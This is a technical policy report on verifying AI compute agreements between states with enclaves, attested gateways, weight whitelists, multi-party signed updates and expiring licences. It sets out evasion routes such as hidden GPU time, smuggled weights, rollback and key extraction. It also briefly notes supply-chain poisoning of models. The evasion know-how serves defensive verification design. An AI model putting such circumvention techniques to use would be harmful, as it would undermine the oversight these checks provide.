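A treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has a strict threshold of 10^24 operations. The secret run would reach it in

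10^24 ÷ 10^17 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

Training rarely uses a chip's full speed, but even at 40 per cent of full speed, the run would take about 289 days, less than a year. To be sure that A could not reach the threshold within a year even at full speed, B would have to account for all but about 32 of the data centre's 10,000 GPUs, or about 0.3 per cent of its capacity.

If B had a complete list of the GPUs and required every one to attest, A could no longer set aside 100 of them for the secret run. But A could take each GPU out of its approved enclave for 14 minutes a day, which also adds up to 1 per cent of total GPU time. If B checked randomly chosen GPUs at random times, each check would have a 1 per cent chance of finding one in use for the secret run, and 300 checks would give about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one.

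This works only if A cannot restart the approved software before answering. Gloria Z describes a test that could help, in which B asks for a quick calculation using weights that should already be in the GPU's memory. A GPU that had to load them first would answer too late. However, a GPU with room for a second model could pass the test and still do secret work.

The GPU's performance counters could show how much work it did, but Meta notes that Nvidia's confidential mode blocks access to them because they could leak information about the data. B could also measure the building's electricity use, but normal changes in demand could easily hide a 1 per cent difference.

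### Should A and B use commercial enclaves?

The strongest argument for commercial enclaves is that servers with them are already on sale, while a new monitoring processor in every AI chip is years away. Companies also have a reason to keep improving them, since customers will pay for privacy and want proof of it. Gloria Z argues that governments could build on this work instead of asking companies to pay for a separate inspection system.

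Enclaves could also make monitoring less intrusive. Inside the enclave, the approved software could run safety filters and record how much computing each job used. B would check this code without ever seeing what A's citizens typed. Without some such method, a government might have to choose between reading people's conversations and not knowing whether a company applies its safety rules.

One argument against using an enclave is that B's opponent may go further than a commercial customer's. A cloud company might cut corners to save money, but it is unlikely to open its own servers and fit interposers, so chip makers have little commercial reason to defend against that. A's government might do it, and might also get help from a chip maker. Neither side can fully inspect the chips, because their designs and manufacture are secret. Gloria Z considers the manufacturers' control of the keys one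 of the biggest unsolved problems, and also worries about neglect, such as operators who stop installing updates or ignore lists of revoked keys.

Gloria Z still concludes that the security flaws are fixable. That seems plausible for the memory attacks, which better encryption circuits could stop in future chips. A fix for the second workload seems less likely, because stronger isolation around one enclave provides no information about the others.

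The usefulness of commercial enclaves therefore depends on who A and B are. If A is a company and B its regulator, enclaves in an independently guarded data centre could provide good evidence about the software, provided the regulator also accounts for every GPU. If A and B are rival states, they should put the enclave inside a sealed enclosure and assume that A may eventually extract its keys. The gateway's program is much smaller than an AI model, so they could also avoid using commercial server chips in the gateway. Gloria Z points to OpenTitan and Caliptra, two projects that publish designs for security chips. An open chip could hold the gateway's keys and measure its software, and engineers from both sides could check the design before manufacture.

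## Checking at start-up that only approved model weights are loaded

B can use attestation to check that the gateway is running the agreed program. The program's main job is to compare every model A tries to load with the weight whitelist and block any that isn't listed.

### From power-on to the first model

The weight check comes at the end of the boot chain, because a loader that someone has altered could approve any file. A gateway that blocks unlisted models would start like this:

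1. Secure boot runs from the read-only code through the firmware and the bootloader to the core of the operating system, with each stage checking the next.
2. The operating system checks the loader (the program that reads model files) and the loader's settings.
3. The loader checks that A and B have both signed the whitelist.
4. When an operator requests a model, the loader hashes the model's files and looks for the result on the whitelist.
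5. If the hash is there, the loader releases the key that decrypts the weights, or opens the data path to the AI chips. Otherwise it does neither.

Tinfoil's *attestation architecture* describes a commercial service that checks components in a similar order, starting with the firmware, then the operating system, a settings file that must match a known hash, and finally the weights. Ansari lists secure boot among the features of Nvidia's H100, so the H100 has the lower part of this chain, but its signed firmware can still run a model that is not on the approved list.

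If the weights are encrypted, the loader must decrypt them before it can hash the original weights. The whitelist could instead contain the hash of the encrypted file, but then B would need proof that this file contains the approved model. It is simpler for the gateway to decrypt the file in its own protected memory, hash the result, and pass on only weights whose hash is on the whitelist.

Errors in the read-only code are the hardest to repair. Baker and colleagues note that manufacturers often burn this code into the chip, so nobody can correct it later, and that researchers have found permanent flaws in Apple's chips. They also warn that malicious firmware could hide changes to itself when it reports on its own state. They propose taking sample chips apart and scanning the memory that holds the first stage, which is practical only if that stage is short. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud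 Compute* describes a safeguard similar to giving the gateway two security chips. Where a compromised component could leak users' data, the attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent companies.

A might also start the gateway correctly, pass B's check, and then run different firmware overnight. Baker and colleagues suggest an irreversible counter that goes up with every clock cycle the device spends without approved firmware. The counter has to be large, because at a billion cycles a second a 32-bit counter would return to zero after about four seconds. A 64-bit counter would last more than 500 years.

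### Checking every later load

AI servers usually read the weights from a disk after starting up, and their operators can swap models without restarting. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* suggests that a typical operator may have to verify dozens of model versions a day. A check run only at start-up would miss nearly all of them.

Tinfoil (2026) puts a hash of the weights into the operating system's start-up settings, which the enclave's measurement covers. A part of Linux called dm-verity then checks every block of data that the server reads from the disk, and returns an error instead of the data if a block doesn't match. Because dm-verity checks each block as the server reads it, it also catches changes made to the disk after an earlier signature check. Android phones have protected their system files in this way since 2013.

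Tinfoil's arrangement ties a server to the models named in its settings. A and B could instead put the public keys for the whitelist in those settings. The loader could then accept any listed model while the server was running, and B would know from the measurement which keys the loader was using.

The check also has to cover every route into the AI chip. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) explain that Nvidia's GPUDirect technology can copy weights into a GPU from storage or another machine without going through the ordinary processor, so a check on that processor would miss them. Their system therefore hashes the weights on the GPU as they arrive. However, it assumes that the user is honest and worried about someone else altering the model, whereas B is worried about the user. B would need proof that the GPU had run the check, such as hardware attestation, which *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity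 Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* lists as a future capability of its own, similar system.

A gateway on the building's network link can't stop servers from loading a model already stored inside the building. A and B could therefore remove the disks from the AI servers and keep all model files on the far side of the gateway, so that every load would have to pass through it.

### Hashing a terabyte

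Suppose a model has 500 billion weights of two bytes each, or one terabyte in all. A processor that hashes 2 gigabytes a second needs 500 seconds to hash them all. Sixty-four such processors sharing the work need about 8 seconds, provided that the storage can deliver 128 gigabytes a second.

An ordinary SHA-256 hash of the whole file can't be computed in parallel, because each step needs the result of the previous one. Gan and Ghodsi found that hashing a model with 1.6 billion weights on an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. If each weight took four bytes, hashing a terabyte at the slowest speed would take more than an hour.

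A Merkle tree removes the delay. The loader splits the file into blocks and hashes each one separately, so many processors can work at once. It then hashes the results in pairs, hashes those results in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, is left. With blocks of 4 MiB (4,194,304 bytes), the terabyte has

10^12 ÷ 4,194,304 ≈ 240,000 blocks

The tree needs 18 levels of pairing, since 2^17 is about 131,000 and 2^18 is about 262,000. The whitelist has to store only the 32-byte root.

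To check a single block, the loader needs the block and one neighbouring 32-byte hash from each of the 18 levels, or 576 bytes of hashes. It can therefore send a checked block to the AI chip while the rest of the model is still on the disk. If a disk error corrupts one block, the loader can reread those 4 MiB instead of starting over.

Tinfoil uses much smaller blocks of 4 kilobytes. Each needs its own 32-byte hash, so the tree adds about 0.8 per cent to the size of the model, or 8 gigabytes for a terabyte. With 4 MiB blocks, the tree for the same model takes up only about 15 megabytes. Small blocks suit programs that read a little at a time, but a server usually loads a whole model, so A and B could use large blocks.

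In Tinfoil's tests, loading from a fast drive took about 80 per cent longer when every block was checked, so a 100-second load would take 180 seconds. Once loaded, the model runs at full speed, so the delay matters little on a server that keeps one model for a week. A server that swaps models every few minutes would benefit more from hashing on the GPU, which Gan and Ghodsi found to be up to 269 times faster than hashing on their ordinary processor.

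### What the hash has to cover

A weights file is a long row of numbers, and what the numbers do depends on how the software reads them. For example, the 16 bits 0011111110000000 mean 1 in one common AI number format (bfloat16) and 1.875 in another (float16). Someone could change the behaviour of a model without touching the weights, so each entry on the whitelist should also cover:

- The number format, and the name, shape and order of every tensor. Tensors are the tables of numbers that make up the weights.
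- The architecture, which determines how the layers use those tables. An altered version could skip a layer.
- The tokenizer, which turns text into numbers and back. If someone exchanged two of its entries, the model's "no" could appear on the screen as "yes".
- Any adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a larger model.
- The configuration, including the template that wraps each user's message. A hidden instruction in the template would reach the model with every question.

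Most random changes to these items would simply break the model, but an adapter can give it a new skill. In the most common kind, the software adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, to a table of original weights W:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. The adapter's two thin tables might contain 262,144 in total, or 0.4 per cent as many. Adding the adapter doesn't change the file with the original weights, so that file still passes the check. The whitelist therefore has to list each approved combination of model and adapter, and an entry for a model without an adapter should be explicitly marked as having none.

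*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when the signature covers only part of a release, such as the weights. Templates and other small files can often still be changed. Signing the whole release and verifying all of it when the model runs prevents the attack.

Companies already have tools for signing model weights. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) proposes that publishers sign the models they upload, and offers an open-source library to do so. OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, has a format that puts the hashes of weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets in one signed list. NVIDIA uses this format to sign the models in its catalogue, and IBM has published signed versions of its Granite models.

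These tools leave two gaps for A and B to close. First, the signer can leave files out of the signature, because Sigstore's library has a setting for files to ignore. The agreement should specify which files the signature must cover. Second, checking the signature is usually optional. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that publishers sign models but that checking the signature when a server downloads one remains a manual step. The closest existing tool adds the check only to jobs that carry a certain label, so A could avoid the check by leaving off the label.

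### One model, many hashes

Operators often change a model's files for good reasons. They may divide a terabyte of weights into 50 files instead of 100, which changes the hash of every file but none of the weights. They may also spread a model over eight GPUs, each holding an eighth of every table. If the file stores a table row by row, a GPU that holds only some columns needs numbers scattered throughout the file, and its share matches no block in the Merkle tree. The simplest solution is to check the complete model first and then let signed software divide it.

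Quantisation is harder to deal with because it changes the weights. To save memory, software replaces each 16-bit weight with a shorter code, for instance 4 bits long, and stores a scale for each small group of weights. Multiplying the code by the scale gives roughly the original weight. The signature on the original model can't be used to check the smaller file that people run.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of models in one popular quantised format, of which 198 were suitable. For 148 of these, the weights and calibration data needed to reproduce the files seemed to be available. But none of the 198 recorded enough about how the publisher made the files for an outsider to reproduce them reliably.

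They then tried to recreate eight quantised files from four of these collections. Using only the publisher's description, they matched one. They then added two missing details, the number format the publisher had used for each tensor and a compiler setting that affects rounding, and matched seven files on one type of processor and five on another.

The compiler setting decides whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. With three-digit arithmetic, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.01 if the processor rounds the product first, and 0.0088 if it rounds only at the end. Such a small difference can make the software choose a different scale, which changes the codes. In a separate test, fixing the setting gave identical files on both types of processor. It had no clear effect on quality in the one model measured.

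Quantisation may also use a calibration file that records which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai recalculated one from the same text as the publisher and got values that typically differed by about 0.005 per cent. When they quantised the model with the recalculated file, 141 of its 335 tensors came out different. B needs the original file because it can't count on recreating it.

Accepting a file that is almost the same as B's own copy would be risky. Liu and Tsai estimate that an attacker could hide small changes to about 0.2 per cent of the weights, or 140 million in a model with 70 billion, among the differences that arise without tampering. Their statistical test did not detect some carefully aimed changes at all. A and B should therefore produce each quantised version separately with the same settings, and list it only if the two results are identical. The list would be short, since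 twenty models in five number formats would need only 100 entries.

### What a match tells B

A match shows that A is loading the model that A and B approved. B can then apply earlier test results to a machine it can't enter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this as a way to establish that a model is authentic, which requires the same code and weights to run in the evaluation and in normal use.

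The start-up check does not improve the evaluation. If the tests missed a dangerous ability, every approved copy has it. B also has to test the version that A will run, because someone can prepare a full-precision model so that quantising it correctly produces a harmful one. Liu and Tsai point out that their method would reproduce such a file perfectly and detect nothing wrong.

B also can't learn from the start-up check what A does with the model. The same approved weights can help someone write a letter or plan a cyberattack, and A can run 10,000 copies to do research that the agreement forbids. B would need limits on use to prevent this, or records of use to detect it.

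### Blocking or recording unlisted weights

A gateway that blocks unlisted models makes A's engineers wait for B's approval each time they adjust a model. If the gateway only records what is loaded, they can load the new version at once, and the gateway stores its hash and the time. Cankaya and colleagues take this record-only approach with all the data that enters or leaves a data centre.

B can identify the model behind a recorded hash only if A still has the file. If A deleted it, B would know that an unlisted model had run but not which one. The agreement should therefore require A to keep every version and treat a missing one as a violation. If A loaded 24 new versions a day at 140 gigabytes each, it would have to store about 3.4 terabytes a day, or 1.2 petabytes a year, which is feasible for a large data centre.

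A compromise would be to let unlisted models run on a few chips, where A's engineers could experiment, and block them everywhere else. Eight GPUs that each do 10^15 operations a second would take about four years to reach the strict training threshold of 10^24 operations used earlier. But eight GPUs might be enough to run a finished model that helps someone design a weapon, so the compromise suits an agreement about large training runs better than one about dangerous models.

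### Getting past the check

A could load an approved model and then change it. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity no longer protects them, and software with permission to write to that memory could replace them. The GPU's system software could make the memory read-only as soon as the check was complete. B could also have the weights hashed again in GPU memory, without warning. Gan and Ghodsi's system can hash each layer separately, but B should check every layer, because a random sample could easily miss a single altered one.

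A could also bring in a forbidden model disguised as ordinary data, such as a set of photographs. Baker and colleagues warn that the real weights could be encoded in harmless-looking inputs or outputs. A limit on incoming data would help only for services that handle little besides text. Suppose a group of servers answers typed questions and receives 10 kilobytes a second. A model with 70 billion weights, quantised to four bits each, takes up 35 gigabytes and would take about 40 days to arrive at that rate. But if 1,000 users each upload a one-megabyte picture every minute, the same amount of data arrives in 35 minutes.

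Smuggled weights are useless without a program that runs them, but AI chips can run almost any program. If A can start its own software, that software can read the "photographs" and use them as weights without calling the approved loader. Checking weights therefore requires checking code too. The gateway or the server would have to refuse every unlisted program, including the small ones that run on the GPU. It would also have to exclude general interpreters such as Python, or approve every script they run, because an approved interpreter will run any script it is given.

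Similarly, servers in Apple's Private Cloud Compute must run software that Apple has approved. This works for a service whose software changes every few weeks. In a research centre, where engineers write new code every day, B would have to approve changes constantly or rely on records.

B could also try to leave no room for a second model. Baker and colleagues suggest that a monitoring device might send a cluster enough data to fill its memory, and then check that the cluster can return it. Suppose a GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory and an approved model uses 70. If the gateway sends the GPU 9 gigabytes of random numbers, which A can't compress or recompute later, only 1 gigabyte remains for anything else.

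A could move the random numbers to another machine and fetch them when the gateway requested them. The gateway can detect this by setting a time limit on a simple calculation that uses all 9 gigabytes, so that reading the data takes most of the time. An H100 can read the data from its own memory in about 3 milliseconds, but fetching it over a link of 128 gigabytes a second would take about 70 milliseconds. The gateway has to be close to the GPU, because a message between two countries can take longer than that. The service would also have to pause during the test, since it normally uses the spare memory for its users' conversations.

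### Workload certificates

Even with these controls, B would have to work out which numbers in memory are weights. Baker and colleagues propose that A declare this for every job, and that the system software on the chips check the declaration and sign a record of the job. They call the record a hardware-backed workload certificate. The scheme assumes that all AI chips and ordinary processors in the cluster have secure boot and that tampering with them would leave a trace.

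Before a job starts, A declares whether it is training a model or using one, and which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data. The system software compares this declaration with the code and with what happens during the job. In training, the chips repeatedly combine their results to update the weights. If A has declared that it is only answering questions but the supposed weights keep changing, the declaration is false. The software could also detect if a location declared as users' data was being used like weights.

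The system software can run these checks. Alternatively, B could run its own checks inside an enclave, which would keep the tests secret from A. The enclave would return only a few bits, to limit how much of A's data could leak. Or the software could sign a log of the job for B to test later in a secure facility. The certificate could include the hash of the weights, and B would compare that hash with the whitelist.

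A might simply hide the certificate for a forbidden job. Baker and colleagues offer several ways to expose this:

- The chip keeps a permanent count of the certificates it has issued. If the count is 41 and A presents 40, one is missing.
- The chip keeps the certificates in its working memory, and B checks that the power has never been off.
- Each certificate states how much computing the job used, and B compares the total with what the chips could have done.
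- The chip loses some of its functions unless it regularly sends in its certificates and receives confirmation.

Comparing totals requires accurate figures, since even 1 per cent of the capacity of 10,000 GPUs could be enough for a secret training run, as in the earlier example. Counting certificates would be a useful second check, because the count doesn't depend on how busy the chips were.

A could also connect chips that don't issue certificates and use them for the forbidden part of the job. To prevent this, the approved chips would have to reject connections from any chip that couldn't prove it was running the same system software.

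The counting is probably easier to build than software that recognises false declarations. Baker and colleagues list recognising them as an open research problem, because A can write code that deliberately hides what it does. Until somebody solves this, B would do better to accept only programs that its engineers have already reviewed.

### Encrypting weights for particular chips

A and B could control which chips can read a model instead of inspecting everything a chip does. The model's owner encrypts the weights once with a random key, then encrypts that key separately with the public key of each approved chip. For 10,000 chips, the owner needs only one encrypted copy of a terabyte file, plus encrypted keys that might take up a few megabytes. A thief who copies the file can't use it without an approved chip.

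Tinfoil's customers can protect private models in a similar way, by giving the key only to an attested enclave. The Future of Life Institute suggests that a country could lease its advanced models to allies on these terms.

Encrypting model weights with a chip's public key protects their owner against theft, but it does not stop A from running an unlisted model. Anyone can encrypt a file with that key, so A could prepare any model for its own chips. To prevent this, the chip would also have to require signatures from both A and B before loading any weights. Even then, if A extracted the private key from one approved chip, it could decrypt every model prepared for that chip, including models that belong to B.

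### Chips with fixed weights

A more drastic option is to build the weights into the chip's circuits, which would make it impossible to load another model. Gloria Z considers this theoretically possible. B's engineers could then compare sample chips with the approved design, instead of hashing a weights file.

But each model would need its own chip design and manufacturing process. Companies release new models often, and demand shifts between them, so a data centre could be left with thousands of chips for a model that nobody wants. Gloria Z therefore doubts that the idea would meet the industry's needs. It might still suit a model that both governments expected to use unchanged for years.

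*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends early work on a less restrictive chip that could run models but not train them. This would prevent training without tying the data centre to one model, but the chip could still run any finished model, so B would also need the whitelist.

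## Changing the approved list: signatures, rollback and revocation

Few data centres could use the same set of models for years, so A and B will have to keep changing the whitelist and sometimes the firmware that enforces it. Anyone who can sign these changes can control what the gateway allows.

### One update from start to finish

Suppose version 57 of the list is in force and A wants to add a model. The update could go like this:

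1. A brings the model to the secure facility that both sides trust, with its tokenizer, settings and every other file that the entry must cover.
2. B's engineers test it there, including each quantised version that A plans to run.
3. The two sides write out the complete new list, with its version number (58) and an expiry date. Each side hashes the list on its own computer and signs it with a key that it keeps off every network.
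4. A carries the signed list to its gateways by any route, even on a USB stick, because a gateway will reject an altered copy.
5. The gateway checks the signatures and checks that 58 is higher than the last version it installed. It saves the list, then records the new number.
6. B sends a fresh random number, and the gateway signs a report with that number, the list's hash and version, and its own firmware version.

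Sending the complete list each time makes removals harder to avoid. If version 58 adds a new model and drops an old one, A can't install the new model without losing the old one.

Firmware updates can use the same process. Petrie and Aarne give sample code that hashes the new firmware and counts valid signatures from authorised signers. The code counts each signer only once, so B cannot satisfy a two-signature rule by signing twice. They also recommend signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge.

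### Two signatures or three of five

If A and B must both sign each update, either can block one. The more cautious state can therefore keep a model off the list, but the more tolerant one can keep a listed model from being removed, because a removal also takes both signatures. And if A loses its only key in a fire, nobody can update the gateways again.

A threshold rule requires any k signatures out of n. Under a 3-of-5 rule, A, B and three other states (C, D and E) would hold one key each. The signers can combine their contributions into a single threshold signature, or the gateway can count separate signatures. Blocking an update takes n − k + 1 refusals, which is three here. A could not block an update alone, and C, D and E could approve one even if both A and B refused.

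*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that a majority could vote to slow down a type of chip used mainly by one state, or press the leading AI developer to share its technology. It therefore expects major states to insist on a veto, and suggests that smaller states could share one signature as a bloc. A and B could also keep their vetoes in a larger group. For example, A and B could have three votes each, and C, D and E one each. If an update needed seven of the nine votes, it would need the support of A, B and at least one of the others.

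| Rule | Who can block an update | Who can force one on A | Keys a thief needs | Keys the group can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both sign | A or B | Nobody | 2 | None |
| Any three of five | Any three states | Any three of the other four | 3 | Any 2 |
| A, B and one of C, D and E | A, B, or the other three together | Nobody | 3, including A's and B's | 2, but not A's or B's |

Petrie and Aarne add that different kinds of update could need different numbers of signatures. For example, either state might be able to suspend a model for 14 days, while permanent removal would need both states to sign. The agreement would have to limit the number of suspensions, or B could keep A's main model switched off by repeatedly renewing the suspension.

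Signers could also approve a second, secret version of the firmware for their own gateways. A valid signature on one update doesn't rule this out, and Petrie and Aarne point out that proving nobody signed another probably requires evidence from every device that holds the key. If each of these devices numbered its signatures, a gap in the numbers would reveal a missing one, as with workload certificates.

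### Stopping a return to old versions

The signatures on version 57 of the approved list are still valid after version 58 replaces it, so A could reinstall version 57 and load a model that version 58 removed. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that only goes up. The gateway refuses any version numbered below the counter.

Fuses make a good counter because nobody can restore a burned one. Each step burns one more fuse, so 100 fuses count to 100. An ordinary binary counter wouldn't work, because going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) means turning two ones back into zeros. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. Updating the list weekly would use up 100 in less than two years.

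A and B could save the fuses for firmware and keep the list's version number in rewritable memory. But A might copy that memory before an update and restore it afterwards, and the old record would pass a signature check even though it was out of date. Petrie suggests a solution to the same problem in licensing. Here, the gateway would send out a random number at each start and wait for a signed reply naming the current version, so someone would always have to be available to answer.

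B should also ask for the counter's value in every report, because a gateway that runs firmware version 13 with its counter at 12 could still return to version 12. Once the counter reaches 13, however, the gateway cannot go back to version 12, even if version 13 keeps crashing. It would be sensible to try new firmware on a few gateways for a week before advancing the counters.

The counter does not force anyone to install an update. If B's data centres have gateways too, A could put off installing stricter rules until after B has installed them, leaving only A able to break them. To prevent this, the two sides could agree on a date for the update and exchange reports that day.

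### When a model or firmware version proves unsafe

Removing a model from the list stops the next attempt to load it. A copy already in GPU memory keeps running, perhaps for weeks, unless the update also makes the servers unload it. The list may include several quantised versions and adapters of the model, so each entry should record which model it came from. A will still have the files and could run them on hardware the gateway doesn't cover.

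Faulty firmware is more serious because it may leave the gateway unable to enforce any list. Petrie warns that one flawed release could stay exploitable indefinitely on chips whose owners never install the fix. If the flaw lets A forge the gateway's reports, B could not trust a report that the fix is installed and would have to send inspectors.

If a signing key is stolen, as has happened with games consoles, an update has to replace the matching public key. The update also has to advance the counter so that A can't bring back firmware that trusts the stolen key. Nvidia's documentation for the H100, which Petrie quotes, lists both rollback protection and key revocation. The design with thousands of tiny off-switches appears less flexible. According to Ansari, it stores its public keys in memory that can't be changed after manufacture, so a leaked key could remain valid for the life of the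 chip.

### Licences that expire

One way to make A install updates is to let its permission to use the hardware expire. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it has a current licence from a regulator. Petrie's version, designed for US export controls, uses a small signed file containing the chip's number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles.

When the chip starts, it checks that the licence is for that chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key. It then records the licence as used and counts down the allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the owner can request licences by email and copy them over by hand.

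Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which last about 12 days at a billion cycles a second. If the chip burned one fuse per licence and had 100 fuses available, each licence would have to last at least 18 days to cover a five-year life. Switching the chip off also wastes the rest of the current licence, unless the chip has secure memory to record how many cycles remain.

A could collect licences in advance, so that a refusal by B would take effect months late. Petrie proposes making A prove that it has used its old licences before it gets new ones. A could also save up cycles by leaving chips idle. Licences with an expiry date would prevent this if the chip had a clock that A couldn't alter. Petrie thought in 2024 that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, but he had no access to the chips' private designs.

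For FlexHEG, Petrie and Aarne propose that each licence specify the oldest firmware it will work with. With three-month licences, A could ignore an update for up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce this delay but create more work for operators. A data diode, which carries data in only one direction, could deliver frequent licences to an isolated site without letting secrets out.

Alternatively, the firmware itself could expire. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a lifetime of about a month for the first versions, while engineers are still finding bugs, and longer lifetimes later. All the approving states would sign each new version, but if they disagreed about a replacement, a smaller number of them could extend the current version.

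That compromise doesn't work with only two states. If an extension needs one signature, A can extend its own firmware forever. If it needs two, B can shut down A's data centre by refusing to sign. A third signer would help, but then any two of the three could refuse to sign until the other met their demands. An approver might also sign the new rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.

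### Stop, or keep running and report

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a chip that shuts down or runs at reduced capacity when its licence runs out. A gateway could instead let everything continue and tell B that the licence has run out.

A gateway that can stop chips gives B power over A whether or not A has kept the rules. A state that had secretly found a way around its own gateways could refuse to sign anything, disabling its rival's chips while its own kept working. A gateway that only reports can't be used this way. If talks fail, A's hospitals can keep using their models, and B has a dated record of the breach.

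The drawback of reporting is that all of A's chips remain available for forbidden work. If the agreement collapses, both sides can switch to that work immediately. Gateways that block forbidden work would slow the switch, unless one side knew of a flaw that unlocked its own chips but not the other side's.

One compromise is a permanent set of basic rules that the device falls back on. These rules could always allow small clusters to run anything, and large clusters to run models that both sides had already approved as safe. Petrie and Aarne note that nobody could repair a security flaw in this fallback without the operator's cooperation. According to the other FlexHEG report, the fallback would be too difficult for early devices.

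A and B could start with reporting. Later, they could let licences stop the chips used for AI research, where a month's delay is tolerable, and keep the chips that serve the public on the fallback rules.

### The dispute over remote shut-off

China's internet regulator raised these concerns about a real chip on 31 July 2025, when it summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, which was made for the Chinese market. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature.

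Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that its GPUs contain such features and argues that they never should. The company points out that its chips run medical scanners and air-traffic radar. It called built-in switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" (quoted in GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs*, 2025). CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that Nvidia also cited the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government encryption chip that let the authorities decrypt messages. Nvidia was also responding to Washington, where the Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, left room for remote kill switches, according to a press report reposted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*.

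Nvidia has a commercial interest in the denial, and China can't check it because Nvidia's designs are secret. Advocates of verification hardware propose publishing the designs. An essay from IFP, a US think tank, proposes a three-year programme costing about $30 million, in which outside researchers could look for backdoors. Its author also worked on the FlexHEG reports, one of which says that even an open design could hide a subtle weakness. That report mentions speculation that America's National Security Agency had weakened two encryption standards, and proposes that rival states design the hardware together and justify every choice.

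The advocates have a good case on location checks. A chip can prove roughly where it is without giving anyone the power to stop it, and TRT World reports that security specialists think this is possible without compromising the chip or its owner's data. A licence check, however, would let the US government stop a chip by withholding its signature, even though everyone would know about the check and it would not be a hidden backdoor. Publishing the design would not remove that power. China would need its own signing key, which the United States might grant in a treaty but probably not in an export-control scheme.

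A US House committee approved a new version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. This version does not require location tracking or remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes a passage that counts periodic site audits as a security mechanism. Rehman objects that predictable audits give smugglers time to move chips.

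By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to put the act in the annual defence bill, which still had to pass. The act would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But Nvidia privately told one of the bill's sponsors that tracking could be done, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report.

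China restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) lists security, support for domestic chip makers and trade bargaining among the possible motives. The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that some buyers with military ties still asked for Nvidia chips or equivalents in their tenders.

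### Questions for an assessor

An assessor should first ask who holds each key, on what device, and how many people must be present to use it. Three keys offer little protection if one government can pressure all three holders, or if the same company made all three signing devices. The assessor should also ask the parties to rehearse replacing a stolen key.

The assessor should ask how quickly the parties can fix a serious flaw in an emergency, and whether they can do it with fewer signatures than usual. If they can, the assessor should ask what else those signers could change. An emergency power that can only suspend a model for two weeks is much safer than one that can install new firmware. The assessor should also find out what happens to a hospital whose model is suspended overnight, and whether an approved replacement is ready.

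If A withdraws, do its gateways stop, fall back on basic rules or unlock completely? Can A still veto updates to B's gateways, and can A's chips still decrypt models that B supplied? If A must give six months' notice but its licences last only three months, B could shut down A's data centre halfway through the notice period.

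## What phones, game consoles and graphics cards show about locked hardware

Nobody has yet run a verification gateway in a rival's data centre, so the closest evidence A and B have comes from phones, games consoles and graphics cards. Their owners can take them apart at home, and sometimes want to run software that the maker forbids. The makers have tried many of the protections that A and B are considering, and several have publicly failed.

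### How an iPhone protects its keys

When an iPhone starts, its processor runs secure boot, beginning with read-only code that contains Apple's public key. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, if the bootloader fails its check, the phone won't start until its owner connects it to a computer and restores it.

The Secure Enclave, a second, smaller processor in the same chip, handles keys and passcodes. It has its own read-only boot code and is designed to keep its secrets even if an attacker takes over the main processor. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* explains that since the A9 chip, each enclave has generated its own fused root key at the factory, so neither Apple nor its suppliers can keep a copy. The enclave's own software can't read the key and can only use it through an encryption circuit.

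The enclave can also derive further keys from the root key and the hash of the software it has started. If someone alters the software, the hash changes and the enclave gets different keys. A gateway could derive its signing key this way, so altered firmware could not sign reports with the enrolled key. But every legitimate firmware update would also change the key, so A and B would have to enrol the gateway again.

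Like a server enclave, the Secure Enclave encrypts the data it keeps in main memory. Since the A11 chip, it has also given each block of memory a number that changes with every write, and protected these numbers with a hash tree whose root stays inside the enclave. If an attacker puts back an old copy of a block, the numbers don't match and the enclave stops until the phone restarts. Current server enclaves mostly lack this protection, partly because checking a tree over a terabyte of memory would slow them down. A gateway needs much less memory, so it could use a hash tree without slowing down too much.

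Other circuits stop the enclave's clock if its voltage or frequency leaves the safe range. A separate storage chip limits the number of passcode guesses. It adds one to a counter before it checks each guess, so an attacker can't get a guess back by cutting the power. After ten wrong guesses, it erases the protected data. An attacker therefore has a one in 100,000 chance of guessing a random six-digit passcode.

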